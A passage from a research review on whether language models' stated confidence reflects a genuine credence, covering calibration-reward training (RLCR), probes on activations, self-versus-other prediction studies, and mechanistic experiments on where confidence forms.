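Damani and colleagues call their training method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With a for the outcome (1 or 0), as before, a model that reports confidence q receives

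R = a − (q − a)²

If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The expected reward is therefore highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct and reports q = p, which is their Theorem 1.

The first part holds for any proper scoring rule, but the second needs a further condition. As before, S(q, a) is the loss, and λ is the bonus for a correct answer. As p rises, the best achievable reward changes at the rate λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)], so better answers always earn at least as much as worse ones only if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) never exceeds λ. For the Brier loss, this difference is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1. For the logarithmic loss, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which has no upper limit as p approaches zero.

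Damani and colleagues compared the Brier and logarithmic losses on a guessing game with five options, in which the model could also give an invalid answer. A model trained with the Brier loss guessed correctly 34.4% of the time, while one trained with the logarithmic loss gave the invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time. But the logarithmic version did not do this on HotpotQA, where its accuracy was 59.5%.

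The theorem takes p as given and doesn't involve any state of the network. In a footnote, Damani and colleagues say that a limited predictor may still have "subjective uncertainty" about its answer, but the proof doesn't establish that the network has any. The first part of the theorem would apply equally to a separate classifier that judged the model's answers.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) derives the RLCR reward in another way. In its derivation, an external system submits the model's answer whenever the reported confidence is at least some threshold t. The system gains 1 − t for a correct answer, loses t for a wrong one, and gets nothing if it withholds the answer. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score is qa − q²/2, which is half the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore rewards a model for reporting numbers that help someone else make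 decisions, regardless of where the numbers come from.

### RLCR and separately trained predictors

Damani and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. They trained it further on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both relevant paragraphs, a third with one and a third with neither. For each question the model wrote 32 attempts, and training made the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Each attempt contained reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

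One test question asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, which none of the paragraphs gave. The trained model answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4. In its analysis, it noted that Sernas had appeared in both French and Italian films and that the text never stated his nationality. Anyone reading the same paragraphs could have given those reasons for doubt.

For comparison, Damani and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B only to answer correctly, and built three predictors of whether its answers were correct. Two were classifiers, also trained from copies of Qwen2.5-7B, that read the question and the full written solution. One was trained with the logarithmic loss and the other with the Brier loss. The third predictor was a linear probe on the answering model's final-layer activations.

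The table gives results on HotpotQA and average results on six unfamiliar datasets of trivia, science, common-sense and maths questions. Ranking accuracy is how often a correct answer receives higher confidence than an incorrect one, counting ties as half.

| Predictor | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Ranking accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, unfamiliar | Ranking accuracy, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
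| RLCR report | 0.03 | 69% | 0.21 | 68% |
| Classifier, logarithmic loss | 0.07 | 66% | 0.24 | 58% |
| Classifier, Brier loss | 0.09 | 65% | 0.33 | 60% |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 55% | 0.38 | 53% |

On HotpotQA, the classifiers did almost as well as RLCR. Their ranking accuracies were within the margin of error of RLCR's, and their Brier losses were 0.22, against 0.21 for RLCR. RLCR had a clearer lead on the six unfamiliar datasets, where its ranking accuracy equalled or beat both classifiers' every time. The calibration results were less consistent. On TriviaQA, RLCR's calibration error was 0.06 and the Brier classifier's was 0.37, but on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, RLCR's was 0.34 and the Brier classifier's was 0.06.

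Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why RLCR's calibration carries over better to new datasets. Writing about uncertainty may help the model to assess it. The reports also had to adapt as the answers improved during training, which may have made them more robust. Finally, a single network can report its confidence using the representations that produced the answer. Only this third explanation involves private information, and they did not test it.

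They did test the effect of the written analysis by telling the RLCR model to skip it. The calibration error rose to 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on the unfamiliar datasets, about the same as the better classifier's. Much of RLCR's lead in calibration may therefore come from the extra written reasoning. They also trained new classifiers on solutions with and without such an analysis. The analysis helped classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters but made little difference to one with 7 billion, which could apparently detect the same warning signs in the solution itself.

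The comparison is also an imperfect test of privileged information. The classifiers judged answers from the model trained only for correctness, while the RLCR model judged its own answers, so they were not predicting the same mistakes. The classifiers were also hardly outside predictors, since they started with the same parameters as the model they judged. The probe, the only one of the three with direct access to the answering model's activations, did worst on HotpotQA.

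In mathematics, the separate predictors did better at ranking. After training on maths problems, both classifiers had a ranking accuracy of 78%, compared with 67% for RLCR, but all three had a calibration error of 0.10. RLCR matched the classifiers' ranking accuracy only when the model first learned from 500 example analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) provide later evidence on the third explanation in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve maths problems and gave it a "companion", a small four-layer network that reads the model's final-layer activations and predicts whether its solution is correct. The companion had a slightly lower calibration error than RLCR (0.096 against 0.105) and a higher ranking accuracy (90% against 86%), so the answer and the report do not need to share parameters. Because the companion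 reads the model's activations, its success doesn't show that an outsider could do as well. But it suggests that the linear probe did poorly because of the probe or its training, not because the activations lacked the information.

Training on a proper scoring rule also doesn't always produce a near-optimal report. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, and its calibration error on HotpotQA was still 0.23, compared with 0.36 for the version trained only for correctness. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a similar reward had almost no effect on Qwen3-14B. Over 437 training steps, the model's average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while its accuracy ranged from 69% to 81%. The researchers had done little to tune the method, however. If an outside predictor does better than a report like that, the most likely explanation is that the training failed.

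### Models predicting one another

A cleaner test is to have two models predict both their own correctness and each other's. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generalized Correctness Models* with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, which are similar in size and architecture. Both models answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Xiao and colleagues then trained copies of each model, each copy on one model's record of which questions it had answered correctly. A copy's confidence was the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the answer was, or would be, correct.

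In one version, the predictor received only the question and the name of the model that would answer it, and in the other it also received the full response. The table gives the ranking accuracies.

| Model that answered | Predictor | Question only | Question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 76.3% | 83.8% |
| Qwen | Llama | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Llama | Qwen | 75.3% | 87.5% |
| Llama | Llama | 74.7% | 78.8% |

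Qwen was the better predictor in every case, including when the answers were Llama's. Its lead was large when the predictor could see the response, and Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. Qwen gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right, while Llama gets 78.3%. A predictor that knows the right answer can check the response against it.

If either model had privileged information about its own answers, we would expect Qwen's lead over Llama to be larger on Qwen's answers than on Llama's. Without the responses, Qwen led by 3.1 percentage points on its own answers and 0.6 on Llama's. With the responses, it led by 5.4 points on its own answers and 8.7 on Llama's. The two comparisons point in opposite directions, so these results give no consistent sign that either model has an advantage in predicting itself.

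Xiao and colleagues also report how often the predictions were right. In the question-only version, these accuracies are even closer, at 83.1% for Qwen predicting itself and 82.8% for Llama predicting Qwen. But a predictor that always expected Qwen to succeed would score about the same, so the similarity is weak evidence that Llama can predict Qwen as well as Qwen can.

Training might have hidden self-knowledge that the models had before, so Xiao and colleagues had five smaller models predict themselves and one another without training. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five. Mistral-7B predicted its own correctness with a ranking accuracy of 63%, while the other four models predicted Mistral-7B's correctness with accuracies between 74% and 84%.

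Training a model on other models' records can even be more useful for judging its own answers than training it on its own record. When Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, its ranking accuracy for its own answers was 86.7%, compared with 83.5% when they trained it only on its own record. The broader training set had about eight times as many examples, which may explain the improvement. Still, much of what the model learned about mistakes in general evidently applied to its own.

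An outsider who reads the full response may also pick up the model's private information indirectly. Xiao and colleagues found that predictions got worse when they removed the wording of a response and left only the chosen option. A model that writes "I believe the answer is 4" may be revealing uncertainty that a bare "4" would hide. So even if an outsider who sees such wording does as well as the model's own report, the uncertainty may still have had a private source.

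Models that researchers only prompt for their confidence show a similar pattern. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they took one or two typical models and compared each one's confidence, sampled 20 times, with the average confidence of all the models. The average predicted the typical model's correctness better in six of seven comparisons and equally well in the other. On factual questions, the models mostly seemed to agree on which questions were hard and to differ in how readily they said they could answer.

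Mathematics was an apparent exception, because differences in confidence between models predicted differences in performance. But some models were solving the problem when Moran and Whiting asked whether they could solve it, so these models' confidence reflected an attempt at the problem. An attempt is a good basis for a credence, but it doesn't require special access to a model's own abilities.

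### Why agreement can hide privileged information

An outside predictor may match a model's own report on ordinary test questions only because models tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 80 out of 100 questions. A probe that perfectly predicted from the second model's activations which questions that model would get right would also be correct about the first model on those 80 questions, without any information specific to the first model. It would be wrong about the first model on the other 20.

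Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, designed an experiment to address this problem. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA without its paragraphs) and two sets of maths problems (MATH and GSM1K). For each model, they trained probes to predict whether it would answer correctly, using activations from the end of the question, before the answer began. Some probes read the model's own activations and others read those of another model processing the same question.

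On the full test sets, a model's own activations generally predicted its correctness no better than other models' activations did. Gemma's activations were better than the others' at predicting Gemma's correctness on factual questions, but they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' correctness. This suggests that Gemma represents the questions more usefully, rather than that it has more self-knowledge. In mathematics, probes on other models' activations did as well as probes on the model's own.

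The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. Ashuach and colleagues therefore retested the same probes only on questions that one model had answered correctly and the other had not. The probe on the model's own activations now did better than the outside probes in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but it still had no advantage in mathematics.

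The factual advantage was about 5% of the distance between the best outside probe and perfect ranking. When Ashuach and colleagues added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to the comparison, the statistically significant gains were between 1.5 and 3.4 percentage points of ranking accuracy. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the 3.4-point gain implies a rise from roughly 50%, which is chance, to 53%. These figures are averages over the network's layers, and at the best layers the gain reached 8 points.

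The pattern across layers supports the idea that the advantage comes from memory. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and became reliably positive about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, where models are thought to retrieve facts. Each model remembers different facts, so an outside predictor may find it hard to tell whether retrieval succeeded. The difficulty of a maths problem depends more on its structure, which any model can read. But even on factual questions, much of the signal was also available to an outside predictor. Probes that saw only the names and nouns in a question kept between 54% and 75% of their advantage over chance.

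On questions where the two models disagree, the outside model succeeds exactly when the target fails, so anything the outside probe learned from its own model's chances of success now makes its predictions worse. Ashuach and colleagues argue that harder questions alone would not explain why the outside probes lost more accuracy than the models' own probes, but this reversal could explain part of the difference. The results still suggest that each model's activations carry more information about its own success than about another model's. They don't show how much that information would improve a confidence report on ordinary questions, and the full test sets suggest that the improvement would be small.

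A stronger outside predictor might also recover information that these probes missed. The advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA remained when Qwen3-32B was added, but on Mintaka it became less consistent. Since the probes read activations before the model answered, the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained with a scoring rule to report its confidence would use the private information.

Tests of whether models can predict their own behaviour have also given mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their responses, and neither model predicted its own responses better than the other model did when trained on the same data. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour more than explanations from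 other models did, even when those models were stronger.

### From privileged information to credence

If an outside predictor does as well as the model's own report, the model could have achieved its score without private information. It may still have used some, because a model that relies on its own recall and an outsider that relies on a topic's popularity could make the same predictions.

If an outside predictor does as well as the model's own report, that does not show that the model has no credence. Two doctors who study the same scan may both be 70% confident that it shows a fracture. The second can predict as accurately as the first whether the first is right, but both have credences. Even if the outside predictor does better, that is little evidence that the model has no credence. A teacher may know better than a student which of the student's answers are correct, but the student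 still has some degree of confidence in each answer.

The results therefore undermine one argument for the credence view without refuting the view itself. The argument is that a model could predict its own mistakes so well only by consulting its own degree of belief. It fails in mathematics, where outside predictors given the problem and the solution do about as well as the model. For factual questions it has some support, but only from the model's small advantage on a selected group of questions.

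If the model's own report did better than an outside predictor, that would not establish a credence either, because a state can carry information, even private information, without being a belief. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make a related point about introspection. Everything a language model does depends on its activations, including judging whether a film review is positive, so using private activations doesn't show that the model is representing its own states. They accept privileged access as necessary for introspection in a strong sense, but not as sufficient.

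But a credence may not require that kind of introspection. A model's credence that "form" is the right word would be about hares' nests, not about its own activations. The model could answer a question about its confidence by considering the word again and noticing how strong the alternatives are. Private information would support the credence view if it came from a state that also helped determine the answer or guided what the model did next.

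## Which internal state the report reads

To find out whether a confidence report draws on the internal state that produced the answer or on something else, researchers alter the network's activations and check whether its stated confidence changes. The most detailed of these experiments use models that were prompted, not trained, to state their confidence. Studies of models trained on a scoring rule have mostly compared the network before and after training.

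### First-order and second-order confidence

In one perceptual task, a person watches a cloud of moving dots and has to say whether most are drifting left or right. According to first-order theories, she picks the direction with more evidence, and her confidence is how strongly the same evidence favours it. According to second-order theories, her confidence comes from a separate evaluation of her decision. *Metacognition*, a review of research on self-evaluation, draws a similar contrast between models that equate confidence with the evidence for the chosen option and models that emphasise processing after the choice.

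In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) develop a second-order theory. They treat self-evaluation as an inference about a "coupled but distinct decision system", which is computationally the same as judging someone else's performance.

The theories differ most clearly about mistakes. If the same evidence settles both the choice and the confidence, a person should never be less than 50% confident in her choice between two options, because otherwise she would have chosen the other one. If the evaluation has some information of its own, as second-order theories hold, she can press "left" and immediately realise she was wrong. Experiments with people give second-order theories some support. In *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making*, people judged their own accuracy better when information about their response was available to them, as Fleming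 and Daw's model predicts.

In the quiz example, a report based on recall alone is first-order, because the answer process also relies on recall. A report that also uses the question type is second-order. A first-order report depends causally on the answer process's credence and is informative about it, although the reported number may differ from the credence if the model exaggerates. A second-order report can depart from that credence, and can be low even for an answer the answer process strongly favoured.

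This would show that a second-order report is not a readout of whatever credence produced the answer. It wouldn't show that the report is a mere estimate, because a person's confidence after second thoughts is still her credence if she acts on it.

### How Gemma's confidence forms

Kumaran and colleagues investigated when a model computes its verbal confidence and what that confidence represents. Their main experiments used the Gemma set-up described earlier. A line break separated Gemma's answer from the list of ten confidence phrases, and Gemma gave its rating after the colon that ended the prompt. Gemma has 62 layers.

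They considered two hypotheses about when the network works out its confidence. It might do so only at the final colon, by going back to the question and answer. Or it might evaluate the answer as soon as the answer is complete, store the result, and retrieve it when it has to give a rating. Since activations don't depend on later text, any evaluation at the line break must have formed before the network processed the request for a rating.

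To test this, the researchers altered the activations at one token and one layer at a time, in three ways. One was steering. They took 25 correct answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 correct answers it had rated "No chance", and subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. Adding this difference to Gemma's activations should raise its stated confidence, and subtracting it should lower it. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference could not simply reflect whether an answer was right or wrong.

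The patching experiment replaced the tokens of a high-confidence answer with an uninformative average, which cut the stated confidence to the lowest level. It then restored the original activations at a single token to measure how much of the confidence returned. The noising experiment left the answer intact and replaced one token's activations with an average over high-confidence and low-confidence cases.

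| Token altered | Steering | Patching | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon just before the answer | No effect | No recovery | No effect |
| Line break just after the answer | Strong effect, peaking at layers 21–25 | 24% recovery at layer 25 | Partial disruption |
| Next token after the line break | No effect | No recovery | No effect |
| Final colon | Strong effect, peaking at layers 30–35 | Nearly full recovery in late layers | Partial disruption |

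The recovery at the final colon is unsurprising, because the network computes its rating directly from the activations there. The line break is more informative, because altering it changed the rating the network gave more than a hundred tokens later, and this effect peaked at earlier layers than the effect at the final colon. We would expect this if the network stores an evaluation at the line break and retrieves it later.

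What the network stores at the line break includes something specific to confidence, not just the content of the answer, from which it could compute its confidence later. In the swap described earlier, activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one. The reverse swap raised the rating, and both changes were larger than the disruption from swaps between answers with similar confidence.

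Kumaran and colleagues then traced the route by blocking attention between particular tokens. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, they got these results:

- When the final colon could not use the question or answer, about 10% of the ratings changed, no more than in a control condition.
- When it could not use the line break, about 21% changed, with the largest effect at layers 30–36.
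- When the line break could not use the answer, about 20% changed, with the largest effect at layers 22–28.

The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the final colon, though this is not the only route. With the longer prompt, blocking every later token from using the answer changed 70% of the ratings. When only the line break could use the answer, 40% still changed.

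### A separate evaluation, formed in advance

Two further results count against the view that the report simply reads out the answer process. Kumaran and colleagues found that six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the average and the lowest, together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's verbal confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. The ratings are noisy, so these figures are more impressive than they look. When Gemma rated the same answers twice under slightly different prompts, one set of ratings explained only 40% of the variance in the other.

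The colon just before the answer provides more direct evidence, because the network computes the probabilities of the first answer token from the activations there. If verbal confidence were read from the signal that started the answer, altering those activations should have changed the rating, but none of the three interventions changed it. Probes also recovered only about a quarter as much of the variation in verbal confidence from this colon as from the line break. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that verbal confidence reflects a second-order evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

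That seems right about where the report comes from, but the evaluation and the answer may still share a cause. When Kumaran and colleagues altered the colon, the answer was already in the text, and the question was unchanged. The network could have recalled the relevant fact while processing the question, then used that recall both to produce the answer and to evaluate it at the line break. Changing the colon would then leave the rating alone, even though recall influenced both the answer and the rating. Kumaran and colleagues compare their result to factual recall, where networks store facts about a subject at the last token of its name and retrieve them later.

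In the quiz example, the evidence counts against a report that copies the answer process's credence of 0.8, but not against one that uses recall strength as an input. Researchers could test this by weakening the network's recall while it processes the question, then checking whether the probability of the answer and the stated confidence both fall. Token probabilities don't settle the question either, because they depend on wording, as Keeling and Street point out, and so may be a poor measure of any credence that produced the answer.

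The timing is more favorable to the credence view. People have credences about many things that nobody has asked them about, and we would hesitate to call a number a credence if the model produced it only on request. Gemma's evaluation exists before the request, so a defender of the credence view could say that the network has already computed an estimate and can use it, which is what the more plausible functionalist definition requires. This defense would be stronger if the estimate also had other uses, and *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports steering that changes whether a model abstains.

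The prompt's opening slightly weakens the claim that the evaluation is automatic. It told Gemma that it would see a question with an answer Gemma had provided before. A reader of that sentence might expect a request to judge the answer, and a network trained on many such texts might predict one too.

The same general pattern appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, patching and swapping activations at the line break still changed the stated confidence, but noising them did not. Probes found that information about confidence built up during the written reasoning, and that the last reasoning token held about as much of it as the line break did. This suggests that noising the line break did not change the stated confidence because the network could use the earlier information instead. A state that forms before the final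 answer could also influence that answer, so the answer process and the evaluation may be less separate in reasoning models.

Sometimes a model's confidence is mostly set before it starts reasoning. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model stated almost the same confidence when made to answer without reasoning as when it reasoned first, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions. In those cases, the confidence can't have come from the reasoning, even if the reasoning seems to justify it well.

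None of Kumaran and colleagues' experiments used a model trained on a scoring rule. They show what a report can read without such training.

### Information that the stated number leaves out

Even if a network has evaluated its answer, something may distort the confidence it reports. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of this distortion in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, neither trained on a scoring rule. The models answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99.

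Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's confident wrong answers with the correct ones, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. In some cases the model reported much lower confidence in the correct answer. The researchers used these cases to find which connections in the network led it to report high numbers. Fewer than 1% of the connections carried most of the effect, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the bias towards high numbers. The most important components were in the middle and late layers and acted at the last token before the rating. Many of the same components were responsible across three sets of questions.

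Steering ten of these components lowered Qwen's calibration error on PopQA, one of the question sets, from 0.49 to 0.11. For Llama, replacing the components' activations with an average lowered it from 0.57 to 0.02. A lower calibration error doesn't necessarily make the ratings more useful. Llama's Brier loss after the change was 0.16, the same as a model would get if it answered 20% of the questions correctly and always stated 20%. But the experiment shows that a network can add confidence at the last moment, for reasons that have little to do with the answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a related approach by reading an internal signal of accuracy and steering the stated number to match it.

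*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* found that a probe on a forecasting model's activations had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. The stated probabilities were therefore not the best possible reports given the information in the activations.

However, the probe was no better than the stated probabilities at telling correct forecasts from incorrect ones. Its ranking accuracy was 75.6%, and theirs was 75.8%. The model had mostly got the scale wrong. Forecasts stated with 0.75 confidence, for example, came true only 44% of the time. A table that converted each stated number to how often such forecasts came true would have removed most of the error without looking inside the network.

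A report with this kind of error could still honestly express an overconfident credence. The probe did better partly because researchers fitted it to outcomes, which showed how often the model was right in each internal state. The model may never have had that information in a form it could use.

Other models' reports leave out more than the scale. The same researchers trained probes on GLM-4.5-Air, which had no special training in forecasting. The probe had a ranking accuracy of 78%, compared with 69% for the stated probabilities, and it remained clearly more accurate when they excluded cases in which the model's reasoning had already revealed its probability. No conversion table can produce this improvement, because relabelling the numbers doesn't separate cases that share a number.

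*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* found a similar gap on factual questions. A probe read the activations of Qwen3-14B after it had finished reasoning and just before it gave its answer. On TriviaQA, the probe's ranking accuracy was 95%, compared with 82.5% for the model's stated confidence. The probe also had a lower Brier loss on all four sets of questions. The same was true for a second model, Ministral-3-8B.

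The probe mainly detected whether the model knew the answer to a question, rather than whether a particular answer was right. When Qwen gave both correct and incorrect answers to the same question, the probe scored a correct one higher only 65% of the time. Counting how often the model gave each answer did about as well. This matters for the credence view. If a model sometimes says that a hare's nest is a "form" and sometimes that it is a "burrow", a signal about the question might give each answer 70%, but coherent credences in two incompatible answers can't add up to more than 100%.

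Qwen's stated confidences in mutually exclusive answers to the same question added up to 2.29 on average, though the total should never exceed 1.

### What calibration training changes

Training on a scoring rule might connect the stated number to an evaluation the network already computes. It might instead build a new predictor of mistakes that serves only the report, or just move all the numbers closer to the model's average accuracy. The credence view fits best with the first outcome, especially if the existing evaluation has other uses. A predictor that serves only the report would be more like the weather instrument.

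Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* that training mainly sharpens a signal already present in the model. They trained a model with a reward of 2p − p² for a correct answer with stated confidence p, and −p² for a wrong one, which equals the RLCR reward. Its calibration error fell from 0.38 to 0.05, while its accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of its wrong answers stated with more than 70% confidence fell from almost 90% to about 4%.

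They then compared the network before and after training. Training changed the next-token probabilities a great deal at the confidence digit, but very little during the reasoning. They also measured how similarly the two versions of the network arranged the same inputs in their activations at that digit, on a scale where 1 means identically. The similarity was close to 1 in every layer.

The measure can detect larger changes. Guo and colleagues used a different reward to train another copy of the model to flag uncertain steps during its reasoning, and that copy's later layers diverged progressively from the original. But high overall similarity doesn't rule out a new predictor, because a signal that takes up a small part of the activations would hardly affect the similarity. Guo and colleagues also altered activations at the confidence digit, but they consider the results only suggestive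 because they changed a single token.

The models in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* learned to imitate given numbers instead of being scored on their own numbers. The researchers trained two sets on Qwen's written answers. One set learned to state the probe's score for each answer, and the other how often Qwen had answered that question correctly in repeated attempts.

The frequencies matched Qwen's success rate on each question more accurately than the probe's scores did. Yet models trained on the frequencies did worse on new sets of questions, with a calibration error of 0.23, against 0.11 for those trained on the probe's scores. The researchers suggest that a model can easily learn to report what its activations already encode, but has to memorise the rest question by question, which doesn't help with new questions. Models also reproduced the probe's scores more closely than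 the frequencies on questions from their own training set. This supports the idea that successful training draws on existing signals, though the researchers say it isn't proof.

Even when the signal is present, training on a scoring rule can fail to use it. The stated confidence barely moved in the same paper's attempt, mentioned earlier, to train Qwen3-14B with an RLCR-style reward. A simple probe could identify most of this model's mistakes on the same kind of question, so a lack of information can't explain the failure.

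Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, offer an explanation. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers that a model actually states, and most models start by stating a few high ones. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5. They show that the push towards stating a particular value is

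(probability of stating that value) × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

For example, suppose a model answers 30% of a certain kind of question correctly. It states 90% confidence in 98 cases out of 100 and 30% in the other two. With the Brier loss, the push towards 30% is about 0.007. If the model already said 30% half the time, the push would be 0.09, about 13 times as strong. A model that almost never states the right confidence is therefore very slow to learn to state it.

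When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell, but its ranking accuracy, which measures how well the reports separate correct answers from incorrect ones, did not improve. The model had apparently learned to shift between a few confidence values until they were about right on average. A lower calibration error alone is therefore not evidence that training has connected the report to anything inside the network. To address this, Wang and colleagues first train the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence values. After this step, five reinforcement learning methods improved both calibration and ranking accuracy.

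Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, also found that trained models use only a few values. The probabilities of the other digits still held some of the information missing from the digit drawn, so they used the average of the whole distribution instead. For a model trained only to solve maths problems correctly, this raised the ranking accuracy from 77.5% to 86%. For an RLCR model it rose only from 83% to 85%, which suggests that the digit drawn left out less of the information in that model's output.

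Another of their methods, CREDO, reads the confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens instead of a written number, and trains that quantity directly on a squared error. In one run on maths problems, its ranking accuracy was 93%. So RLCR's report was probably well short of the best that the network could learn to give, although CREDO also changes how the model learns to answer, which may explain some of the difference.

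CREDO's training target mixes whether an answer was correct with how often the model got that question right, so its number is not quite an optimal report in the earlier sense either. Suppose the available information implies an 80% chance that a given answer is correct, but the model answers the question correctly only 40% of the time. With an equal mixture and eight attempts per question, a perfectly trained model would output about 0.63 instead of the 0.8 probability that its answer is correct.

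*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* gives more direct evidence of what a scoring rule does by training Qwen3-14B with ConfTuner, Li and colleagues' version of the Brier loss. On three unfamiliar sets of questions, the trained model's reports had an average ranking accuracy of 81.5%, the same as the probe on the original network. We would expect this if training had connected the report to the signal that the probe reads. But on SimpleQA, the hardest set, the reports reached 77% and the probe only 70.5%, so training may also have found or created information that the probe missed.

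The connection seems to have been narrow. ConfTuner scores only the final number, but in about a fifth of responses the model also stated a confidence in its reasoning. In 28% of those, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points, compared with 0.5% before training. In a typical case, the model ended its reasoning with a confidence of around 60%, then reported 20.

Since the loss improved the final numbers, the 20 is probably the better guide to whether the answer is correct. But the model's reasoning still relied on the 60, or at least expressed it. If a single credence had guided both numbers, training should have changed them together. To find out whether either number is the model's credence, we would need to know which one guides its choices.

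## Whether the model's choices follow the reported probability

A credence is supposed to guide what its holder does, so a model's choices are the best evidence of whether a number it reports is a credence or only an estimate. This idea is close to Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion. Several recent experiments apply it by asking models for a probability and for a decision that should depend on that probability.

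### Decision sufficiency

A report has decision sufficiency if, once the report is known, the other available features don't help predict what the model will choose. The model is then equally likely to submit any two answers with the same reported confidence, even if their other features differ.

Outcome sufficiency, by contrast, means that two answers with the same credence have the same chance of being correct. Someone who misremembers phone numbers with repeated digits, but reports how sure she feels and acts on that feeling, has decision sufficiency without outcome sufficiency. A model whose credence takes everything into account, but which always writes "90%", has outcome sufficiency without decision sufficiency, because its choices vary while its report stays the same.

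In the quiz example, suppose the model bases its reported probability on question type alone but decides whether to submit an answer based on recall alone. It submits half of the answers to which it assigns 75% and withholds the other half, so decision sufficiency fails.

But the model's choices may not follow the reported number even when decision sufficiency holds. Suppose instead that the model bases its report on both features. The table compares a version whose choices follow the recall-based credence (0.8 or 0.4) with one whose choices follow the report. A correct answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses either 1 point or 3, so submitting is worthwhile when the probability of being correct is above 50% or 75%, respectively.

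| Recall and type | Report | Credence guides: penalty 1 | Credence guides: penalty 3 | Report guides: penalty 1 | Report guides: penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, A | 0.95 | Submit | Submit | Submit | Submit |
| Strong, B | 0.65 | Submit | Submit | Submit | Withhold |
| Weak, A | 0.55 | Withhold | Withhold | Submit | Withhold |
| Weak, B | 0.25 | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

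At either penalty, an observer can predict from the report whether each version will submit its answer, and a higher report never makes submission less likely. An observer who saw only the smaller penalty might think that the version guided by recall was following its report a little cautiously. When the penalty rises, however, the version guided by the report withholds two more kinds of answer, while the version guided by recall changes nothing. Researchers therefore need to vary the stakes or alter the model's internal state to find out which number guides it.

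### Medical probabilities and medical decisions

Economists who elicit beliefs from people usually assume that their subjects want more money. Nobody knows what a language model wants, so Yamin and colleagues designed tests that work whatever its preferences are. They consider an agent with a belief p about whether a patient has some condition (y = 1) or not (y = 0). The agent attaches a value u(d, y) to taking action d in each case, and it picks each action with a probability λ_d. It chooses those probabilities to maximise

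Σ λ_d E_p[u(d, y)] − C(λ)

where E_p is the average according to the agent's belief, and C is a cost that can make its choices partly random. This covers agents that usually pick the best action but sometimes slip, as well as strict maximisers.

The patient's record enters this formula only through p, which has two testable consequences. First, given p, the action should carry no further information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model reports 30% for a group of patients, diagnoses some and clears the rest. If the patients it diagnosed turn out to be ill more often than those it cleared, the model had information that its report left out. Second, as p rises, the model should shift towards actions that are better when the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues look for any set of values u under which the observed choices shift in this way, so they don't have to assume one.

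They assume that the values depend only on the action and the condition. Without this assumption, we could explain any behaviour by saying that the model happens to like making a particular diagnosis for a particular record.

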